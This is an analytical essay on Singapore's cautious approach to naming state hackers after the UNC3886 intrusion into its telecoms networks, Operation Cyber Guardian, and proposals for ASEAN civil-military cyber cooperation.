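Singapore's record also fits awkwardly into his two categories. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation CYBER GUARDIAN* (2026), the digital minister said the attackers behind two older breaches were likely linked to a foreign government, which she did not name. Hackers broke into the foreign ministry's system in 2014, and others stole more than 1.5 million records from SingHealth, a healthcare group, in 2018. Roy Choudhury writes in *By naming hacking group UNC 3886, Singapore sends a strong message* that the authorities never named the group behind the SingHealth theft. In 2025, by contrast, Singapore named a group but did not confirm a link to any state.

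Faizal favours restraint partly because he fears that accusing another country would feed racism and xenophobia in Singapore, whose population mixes locally born citizens, naturalised citizens and foreigners. He cites the hostility that surfaced in 2021 over a trade agreement with India. But official silence offers only partial protection, since the media linked UNC3886 to China almost immediately.

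He also wants to protect Singapore's non-alignment. Western cybersecurity companies often blame China, and he points out that many have contracts with the US government, which gives them commercial and political incentives to do so. If Singapore endorsed their findings, it might seem to be taking America's side. But although a contract is a reason to check a company's evidence, it doesn't make the finding wrong. Singapore had also already used Mandiant's label, and anyone who looks it up finds the claim about China. Hurel, in a RUSI commentary, calls the implication "crystal clear" to people who know the jargon.

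His last reason is Singapore's relationship with China, which Singapore's foreign minister called a "very bright spot" in September 2024. Faizal thinks it prudent not to let one issue define that relationship. This is the most persuasive of the three reasons. Hurel thinks naming China outright could bring more hacking and quiet economic retaliation. The benefits are also doubtful. Faizal questions whether naming and shaming curbs attacks, and Hurel says regular public attribution may only make attackers change their tactics.

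The same doubt applies to naming a group, which Faizal calls a pragmatic way to deter threats. Teo said UNC3886's members "do not give up easily just because they have been detected or identified".

He concedes that not naming the state behind an attack might embolden attackers, invite scrutiny from security partners who expect transparency, and make it harder to teach the public how serious the threat is. There is a little evidence for the last of these. On the weekend of Shanmugam's announcement, residents at a constituency event asked Teo, "Are we really under attack? How do we know?"

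Faizal would not rule out Singapore naming a state as responsible for a cyberattack if an external military threat combined physical and cyber operations, or if a cyberattack went beyond spying and endangered lives in Singapore. In his example, which involves both situations, a foreign power puts military pressure on Singapore while hackers linked to a state shut down the digital and electrical systems of hospitals nationwide, and people die.

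This threshold is a problem because it depends on what the attack has already done. Hackers can use the same hidden access to spy on a network now and shut it down later, which is why Hurel says the UNC3886 case blurs espionage and disruption. A government that waits for deaths before accusing a state would also make its first such accusation during a military crisis, when a mistake about who was responsible could do the most damage. Ang and Faizal warned about that kind of mistake in 2024. Singapore could reduce the risk by privately warning the suspected state earlier, an option that Hurel includes in her spectrum of responses but Faizal does not discuss.

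Other analysts agree that Singapore is being cautious but differ over how much its approach has changed. Faizal treats the announcement as consistent with Singapore's habits. Hurel sees it as the first time Singapore publicly attributed an incident to an APT group. She calls the method "naming without (fully) naming", but does not expect it to lead to naming states. Many of the experts in Roy Choudhury's article thought it might signal a strategic shift towards exposing state-backed hackers, in line with the global trend.

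The Diplomat's *Calibrated Signals* places Singapore among Indo-Pacific countries that reveal part of what they know. Samoa, with fewer than 250,000 people, publicly blamed APT40 in February 2025 without naming China, though many believe the group works for China's Ministry of State Security. Japan, by contrast, now joins allied statements about Chinese state-linked hackers.

Singapore had not followed Japan by February 2026. In her speech that month, Teo discussed UNC3886 at length, along with Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two groups that American authorities had reported in US infrastructure, but she did not mention China. So far, Faizal and Hurel have understood the policy better than the experts who expected it to change.

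### What the intruders reached

Teo was speaking at an event for the people who had fought UNC3886. Their operation, Cyber Guardian, had begun in March 2025, four months before Shanmugam's announcement, according to The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026). It lasted more than eleven months and involved over 100 defenders from six agencies, including the armed forces' digital service.

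The fullest official account is CSA's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026). UNC3886 targeted all four of Singapore's major telecommunications companies: Singtel, StarHub, M1 and Simba. In one instance the hackers got past a firewall with a zero-day exploit, which uses a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. They took a small amount of technical data, probably to help plan further moves. In another they used rootkits, software that hides an intruder's presence, so defenders had to check whole networks.

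The hackers once gained limited access to critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. CSA found no evidence that they had reached customer records. It says they entered "some parts" of the companies' networks but does not specify how many of the four companies they got into. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that they had breached the perimeter defences of all four.

The companies detected the intruders first and then alerted the authorities. That supports Faizal's interest in private operators. In their April 2026 commentary, he and Chairunnisa welcomed several new measures to help and regulate these operators. The government plans to give owners of critical infrastructure its own threat-detection systems and selectively share classified intelligence with them. By the end of 2027, the owners must also reach Level 5, the highest level of the Cyber Trust Mark cybersecurity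 certification. Their auditors and licensed security providers will face corresponding requirements.

Faizal and Chairunnisa link the certification rule to a weakness that the operation exposed. Hackers increasingly attack less protected systems next to critical infrastructure to get into it. Certification should help close off easy routes, but owners cannot patch unknown flaws. The detection systems and classified warnings are likely to matter more against a zero-day exploit, because they could help an operator notice what an intruder does after getting in.

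The government is also tightening the rules for household equipment. In 2025 the authorities found that some 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers and baby monitors, had become part of a global botnet, a network of hijacked devices that attackers control remotely. By the end of 2027 home routers will have to meet Level 2 of Singapore's cybersecurity labelling scheme instead of Level 1. A rule makes sense because owners have little reason to pay for better security when a hijacked router still works and the attack usually hurts someone else. The rule won't cover baby monitors, though, and many older routers may stay in homes after the deadline.

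Faizal and Chairunnisa add a wartime reason. Hackers linked to Iran reportedly broke into home security cameras in Israel to help aim missiles, and Israel reportedly hacked traffic cameras in Iran to support its strikes.

### Does Singapore have cyber "area denial"?

The commentary's boldest claim is that Singapore's actions together amount to cyber "anti-access/area denial" systems, with the means to "detect, deter, and deny" threats. Soldiers use "anti-access/area denial" to describe weapons, such as missiles and mines, that keep an enemy out of an area or restrict its movement inside.

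Operation Cyber Guardian supports only part of this. Singapore did not deny UNC3886 access, but defenders then limited its movement and closed its entry points, which is a reasonable cyber version of area denial. The companies eventually detected the hackers, but CSA has not said how long the hackers had been inside by then, which is the figure most needed to judge detection. There is no sign of deterrence. CSA is preparing for UNC3886 to try to re-enter the networks, and Teo said the operation had limited the attackers "for now".

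CSA says the damage was smaller than in cyberattacks elsewhere. Teo's comparisons include the April 2025 attack on SK Telecom in South Korea, which exposed the SIM data of nearly 27 million users. This is encouraging, although the agencies that ran the operation are also the main source on how well it went. The hackers may have wanted quiet access more than customer data or a blackout, in which case the lack of visible damage is weaker evidence that the defence worked. Teo told the defenders that Singapore may not be able to stop every attack and must prepare for disruption, which is a more accurate description than the military metaphor.

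Faizal and Chairunnisa say they will give four recent examples of decisive action but number only three. They may have counted the naming of UNC3886 and the operation against it, which both appear under the first number, as separate examples.

Faizal and Chairunnisa next cite the conviction of three Chinese nationals in November 2025 as evidence that Singapore honours the UN norm against the misuse of a state's territory. The men belonged to an organised criminal group, had entered Singapore with fraudulent documents and worked from there on a cyber operation against foreign governments. The case is good evidence that the police can act against hackers in Singapore, but it shows little about whether the country can deter UNC3886, whose members have no need to go there.

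The convicted men used PlugX, malware that groups with suspected state backing have also used. Their case shows a risk in technical attribution as Faizal defines it, because an investigator who relied on the malware alone could mistake a criminal gang for a state's hackers, or the reverse.

### Raids and call tracing

The last numbered example concerns online scams, where Singapore needs other countries' help because many scammers work abroad. In September 2025, Singapore announced a joint operation with Cambodia against scammers in Phnom Penh who had targeted victims in Singapore. The operation shows that police in the two countries can work together on a specific target. Faizal and Chairunnisa cite it as proof of Singapore's resolve, but they give no figures for victims' losses before or after it. A raid can stop one group while others carry on, or the same organisers can start again in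 another building. A lasting fall in losses would therefore be much better evidence of success than the raid.

Singapore made a more ambitious proposal in January 2026 for an ASEAN-wide system that would let authorities and telecommunications companies trace scam calls and messages across borders, with training for countries that need it. The number on a victim's screen is often false, so investigators have to work backwards. The victim's phone company identifies the company that passed it the call, which identifies the one before it, and so on until someone finds the line or account where the call began. One company that keeps poor records or answers slowly can stop the trace. Scammers who call through a messaging app may avoid most of this tracing, since the phone companies then have no ordinary call to trace.

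## What cooperation does he propose for ASEAN, and can it work?

Like call tracing, Faizal's other regional proposals depend on people in other countries sharing what they know. Governments would have to tell one another more than they are obliged to. He wants more use of existing bodies and doesn't ask for an ASEAN body that could compel governments to share. Between 2023 and 2026, his requests expanded from joint workshops to joint responses during an attack.

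### Workshops, technology firms and a pact

In his January 2023 RSIS paper, he suggested that ASEAN's digital and defence officials could work together on the war in Ukraine and on shipping. He wanted the ADMM-Plus expert group on cybersecurity to run workshops on what attackers might learn from the war, and to invite digital and education officials as well as soldiers. Hackers who interfere with navigation in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore could cause an accident and hold up trade. He suggested that cyber and maritime experts plan for this with the patrols and the information-sharing centre that already watch the straits, since they could spot a ship behaving oddly.

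The same paper warns that if war broke out in the Indo-Pacific, technology companies might decide they had less at stake in defending Southeast Asia's networks than they had in Ukraine. Eighteen months later, Ang and Faizal urged ASEAN's militaries to work with such companies, as Ukraine had done, but that doesn't resolve the earlier concern. A company with a large business in China would have reasons to hesitate in a war involving China, even if it had regularly attended conferences in Singapore. A contract requiring it to keep working in wartime would offer more assurance, but Ang and Faizal do not propose one.

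Ang and Faizal also floated cybersecurity pacts like the one China and Russia signed in 2015. Its main features were a mutual promise of non-aggression in cyberspace and support for "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own part of the internet. They hoped that a pact and regular dialogue would make it harder for a third party to trick two states into blaming each other. But they doubted that Southeast Asia could manage it, because ASEAN is not an alliance and its members are neither major powers with a history of rivalry nor leading cyber powers.

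These reasons are odd, because allies have the least need of a non-aggression pact and small neighbours can be rivals too, as Cambodia and Thailand showed within a year. A better reason for doubt is that breaches would be hard to verify. A government that broke the pact could say that patriotic hackers had acted on their own, and its neighbour would struggle to prove otherwise.

In their more modest September 2024 RSIS commentary, they urged militaries to make full use of ACICE's malware-sharing platform, MISP, and to study AI-powered influence operations with civilians and technology companies at the Digital Defence Symposium. They also admitted that sharing is harder for militaries than for civilians, because militaries often keep threat information secret. In *How ASEAN's Cybersecurity Push Could Protect People and Economies*, which he wrote alone that December, Faizal said the new ASEAN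 Regional CERT and the checklist for the UN norms would produce results only if members supplied enough resources, policy thinking and political will.

### Advanced Persistent Defence

In *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace*, published on 30 June 2026, Faizal brought these ideas together as Advanced Persistent Defence (APD). The name turns "advanced persistent threat" around. If hackers can stay inside a network for months, defenders should be looking for them all the time and not only after an alarm. APD has three parts:

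1. Defenders collect intelligence or share information to assess threats.
2. They monitor their systems and hunt for intruders.
3. They respond by limiting the damage an attack does.

Cybersecurity teams have done all of this for years. Faizal adds that civilians and soldiers should do it together, first within each country and then across the region. His example of APD at the national level is Operation Cyber Guardian, in which Singapore's armed forces helped civilian agencies against UNC3886. He calls APD a "mindset" and asks for no treaty, budget or new headquarters. Governments can therefore agree to it easily, but it would be hard to tell later whether they had adopted it.

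He supports the regional part with the adage that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, which is only partly true of computer networks. The ransomware attack on an Indonesian data centre in June 2024 disrupted more than 200 government agencies, all of them Indonesian. A badly defended country endangers its neighbours mainly through its connections with them, such as a shared supplier, a linked payment system or a trusted official's hijacked email account. ASEAN's new Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) should create many more of these connections. Faizal fears that this could make threats "contagious", and the adage will probably be truer in five years than it is now.

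He suggests three steps that members could explore with Singapore when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. The first is to connect the civilian Regional CERT with the incident response teams of the region's militaries, while each side keeps its own mandate. He would give this job to the ASEAN Cybersecurity Coordinating Committee. The only activity he describes is adapting lessons from the CERT's exercises for military use, which is much less than sharing live warnings between the two sides.

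His second step is to use the UN norms as a shared framework. He thinks civilian and military defenders may work separately because they lack trust and define cyberspace differently. In his July 2023 RSIS commentary, he had already asked ASEAN's militaries to agree on what the digital domain includes, and offered his own division into hardware, software and "cognitive" defence, the last of which covers disinformation. Without a shared definition, a military team might treat a fake video as an attack while a civilian team that deals with malware sees no reason to respond.

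Faizal now wants militaries to use ASEAN's checklist to bring the norms into their policies, operations and diplomacy. ACICE and UNIDIR held a first workshop on the norms for ASEAN militaries in April 2026. The norms would help officers agree on what states should not do, such as damaging another country's hospitals. They are less useful for deciding how serious an incident is or whom to call about it.

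The third step is for militaries to use MISP, the ACICE Chat and ACICE's contact points when responding to real cross-border attacks. This step could start soonest, because the tools already exist and only defence ministries would have to agree.

### A hypothetical case: malware in a telephone company

Suppose engineers at a telephone company in one ASEAN member, State A, find unfamiliar malware on a router. Telephone companies in neighbouring State B use the same model of router, and State B's army relies on their lines. A warning about the malware could be delayed before it reaches everyone who needs it.

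Under the present arrangement, the company tells State A's national CERT. If that team decides to share the discovery, it sends its counterparts technical details through the Regional CERT, such as the malware's digital fingerprint and the address of the server it contacts. State B's civilian team can then warn its telephone companies. The regional channel doesn't include State B's army, which has to rely on someone in its own country to pass on the warning. Likewise, if State A's army had found the malware and posted it on MISP, State B's army could look for it while the telephone companies remained unaware.

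Under a full version of Faizal's scheme, the Regional CERT would also alert the military teams. State B's army would check its equipment, post its findings on MISP and ask through ACICE's contacts whether anyone else had seen the same thing. If the malware's server was in a third member state, State A could cite the norm against misuse of territory when it asked for help. These steps might save several days, which would matter a great deal against attackers who use AI to exploit a new flaw within hours.

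This only works, though, if the company and State A are willing to admit to the break-in. State B could also close most of the gap without ASEAN by having its civilian team alert its army. Faizal recognises this when he asks each country to coordinate its own civilian and military efforts. The regional link would therefore be most useful to countries that lack a domestic one, but those countries are probably the least able to act on a warning.

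### When the attacker is another member

Both governments in that example want the malware removed, but Cambodia and Thailand were on opposite sides in 2025, after their soldiers clashed at the border on 28 May. Faizal described the online dispute that July in *Cyber Clashes Between Cambodia and Thailand Threaten ASEAN Stability*, published in Modern Diplomacy. A Cambodian group called AnonSecKh flooded Thai websites with traffic to knock them offline, and Cambodia reported similar trouble from a group called BlackEye-Thai. Thailand alleged that Cambodia was using North Korean hackers, which Cambodia denied. Cambodia's government warned its citizens about fake news, some of it reportedly made with AI to imitate official institutions and the voices of Cambodian leaders.

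The hacker group AnonSecKh claimed 73 attacks in the two weeks after the clash, according to researcher Surachanee Sriyai's *The Thai-Cambodian War of Cyber Attrition*, published by Fulcrum. About 30 per cent targeted government websites and 26 per cent military ones. The group had good reason to exaggerate the number, and flooding a website with traffic usually does no lasting damage.

Thailand said in June 2025 that the dispute had hampered communication with Cambodia about online scam centres. Hun Sen, the president of Cambodia's senate, accused Thailand of supplying electricity and internet connections to the border areas where the centres operate. In July Thailand began legal action against him for alleged political interference through social media. An ASEAN-wide system for tracing scam calls would do little across that border if the two countries' police forces were not communicating.

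Faizal thought online attacks might let both sides satisfy nationalists without shooting, but heavier fighting broke out on 24 July. The accompanying propaganda was often simple. In Fulcrum's *Information as Ammunition*, Surachanee describes how the Thai military asked citizens to post patriotic hashtags, while Cambodian media and influencers shared a video that supposedly showed a Thai jet being shot down. The video was old footage, probably from the war in Ukraine, with a new caption, so making it didn't require AI.

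Fighting resumed on 8 December. In their ceasefire statement of 27 December, Cambodia and Thailand promised to "refrain from disseminating false information or fake news". In *Cambodia-Thailand Border Conflict*, published in Modern Diplomacy, Faizal praised this clause because earlier ceasefires had dealt only with conventional fighting. But the clause does not specify who decides what is false, and each government had already accused the other of disinformation. Either could continue posting the same material and consider its promise kept.

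In the same article Faizal concluded that ASEAN's initiatives "are not designed to address digital conflict" between its members. They spread knowledge of tactics seen around the world and encourage common standards for public information. Using them in this dispute might have cast one member as the aggressor and split the group. He was also unsure whether the ASEAN Observer Team's mandate could include checking the two sides' competing claims online.

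He does not draw this conclusion in the paper on APD that he published less than six months later. There he discusses a lack of trust between civilian and military defenders, but the Cambodian case involves distrust between governments, which a shared platform can make worse. If a Thai officer posted details of Cambodian hackers' tools on MISP, Cambodian officers could learn what Thailand had detected. APD is much less suited to a conflict between members, though it could still help the other members, and it could help Cambodia and Thailand against criminals who rob them both.

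Surachanee largely shares Faizal's diagnosis but proposes bolder remedies. She notes that ASEAN's checklist is non-binding, has no means of verification and does not cover conduct during a dispute between members. She wants ASEAN to adapt parts of the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, into a regional code of conduct. She would also use the Regional CERT for voluntary confidence-building, which might include coordinated public statements about who carried out an attack. Such statements seem unlikely because ASEAN works by consensus, so an accused member would have to agree, and because Singapore avoids naming states even when it is the victim. Her other suggestion, agreed procedures for sharing incident information, has a better chance.

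### Secrets and great powers

Distrust is one reason MISP and the ACICE Chat carry only unclassified information. This is enough to counter common malware and criminal gangs, whose tools appear in many countries. It is much less useful against a group like UNC3886, because a government is likely to keep its best information about such hackers secret while it is still watching them. Singapore decided that its own infrastructure owners needed some classified intelligence. Advanced Persistent Defence would therefore probably help the region more against ordinary criminals than against advanced persistent threats.

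Civilian cooperation has a similar problem. The academic study *Regional Cooperation on Cybersecurity Challenges* (2023) lists the Regional CERT's dependence on members to share intelligence as a main obstacle, along with inadequate trust and the technological gap between members. It recommends a taskforce to enforce regional norms. Faizal's voluntary approach is formally weaker, but ASEAN is far more likely to accept it.

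Outside powers also make cooperation harder. In *Geopolitical Challenges to the Cybersecurity Goals of the ASEAN 2045 Vision* (Modern Diplomacy, June 2025), Faizal predicted that cyber cooperation with China or Russia would worry Western powers and their Asian allies and lead them to counteract it. ASEAN wants to work with all of these powers, but countries that share intelligence usually limit who else may see it. A military that relies on American help may therefore be unable to warn a neighbour that relies on Chinese help. Faizal does not say how APD would handle this.

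### The new strategy and the digital trade agreement

When Faizal wrote about Cambodia and Thailand in July 2025, he expected ASEAN to launch its third cybersecurity strategy that year. ASEAN (2026) has since published it, dated April 2026, though the annex pages are still marked "DRAFT". The strategy covers 2026 to 2030 and makes the Regional CERT a hub for crises and information exchange. The CERT is to build links with companies, foreign partners and other regions' response teams. None of the listed initiatives would connect it to military teams, which is the first step Faizal proposes.

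The committee he wants to make this connection may not be ready either. The strategy describes the Cybersecurity Coordinating Committee as consisting of working groups on cybercrime and on information and media, and reporting to the digital ministers. The description mentions no defence body. The strategy proposes feasibility studies on making the committee ASEAN's main body for cybersecurity coordination and on regional crisis response, which is a slow way to prepare for attacks that take hours. By June 2025, ASEAN had completed 17 of the previous strategy's 19 initiatives, including the Regional CERT, but had not finished a framework for coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure.

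The strategy also suggests that ASEAN declare CERTs to be neutral emergency services that nobody should attack, and calls for policies to keep them neutral in wartime. This raises a problem for Faizal's first step that he does not discuss, because a civilian team that regularly passes warnings to an army would find it harder to claim neutrality, especially if its country were fighting a neighbour. His condition that each side keep its own mandate only partly addresses this. A stricter rule might let the teams share technical warnings in peacetime, but stop the exchange or limit it to threats against civilians when members are in conflict.

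ASEAN members' laws on protecting critical infrastructure are uneven. The strategy lists legislation or regulations in Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Cambodia and Laos have drafts, and a Philippine bill is awaiting approval in congress. The list omits Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Without such a law, a telephone company may have no duty to report a break-in, and without a report, no regional warning goes out.

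DEFA has moved faster. Member states signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026 (Cepeda, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, 2026), and the Philippine president handed it to ASEAN's secretary-general when the summit opened the next day (Nuval, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, 2026). It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and sets common rules in areas including data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

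Countries that are ready can start particular projects under DEFA while others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said this would spare ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. This approach should also limit the weakest-link problem at first, because the earliest connections will probably be between better-prepared countries. The risk will grow as the others join, so they need help before then.

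Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, as DEFA comes into force. In April 2026, Faizal and Chairunnisa urged other ASEAN members to start shaping the 2027 cybersecurity agenda early, through the regional centres that Singapore hosts. Gan's two economic priorities for 2027 are deeper integration within ASEAN and wider cooperation with outside partners.

On the defence side, Joseph Leong aims for a consensus on implementing the UN norms, which gives Faizal's second step official support. Singapore did not necessarily take the idea from Faizal, since ACICE held its workshop on the norms before his paper appeared. His third step also has a willing audience. The Digital Defence Symposium in July 2026 drew more than 300 people from 35 countries (MINDEF, 2026). A meeting that large helps officers make contacts, but they will not reveal much about their own networks there.

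The first step has the least visible support and would need both the digital and the defence ministers. As chair, Singapore can put it on the agenda of both meetings, but it cannot make anyone agree, and Cambodia and Thailand will attend both.
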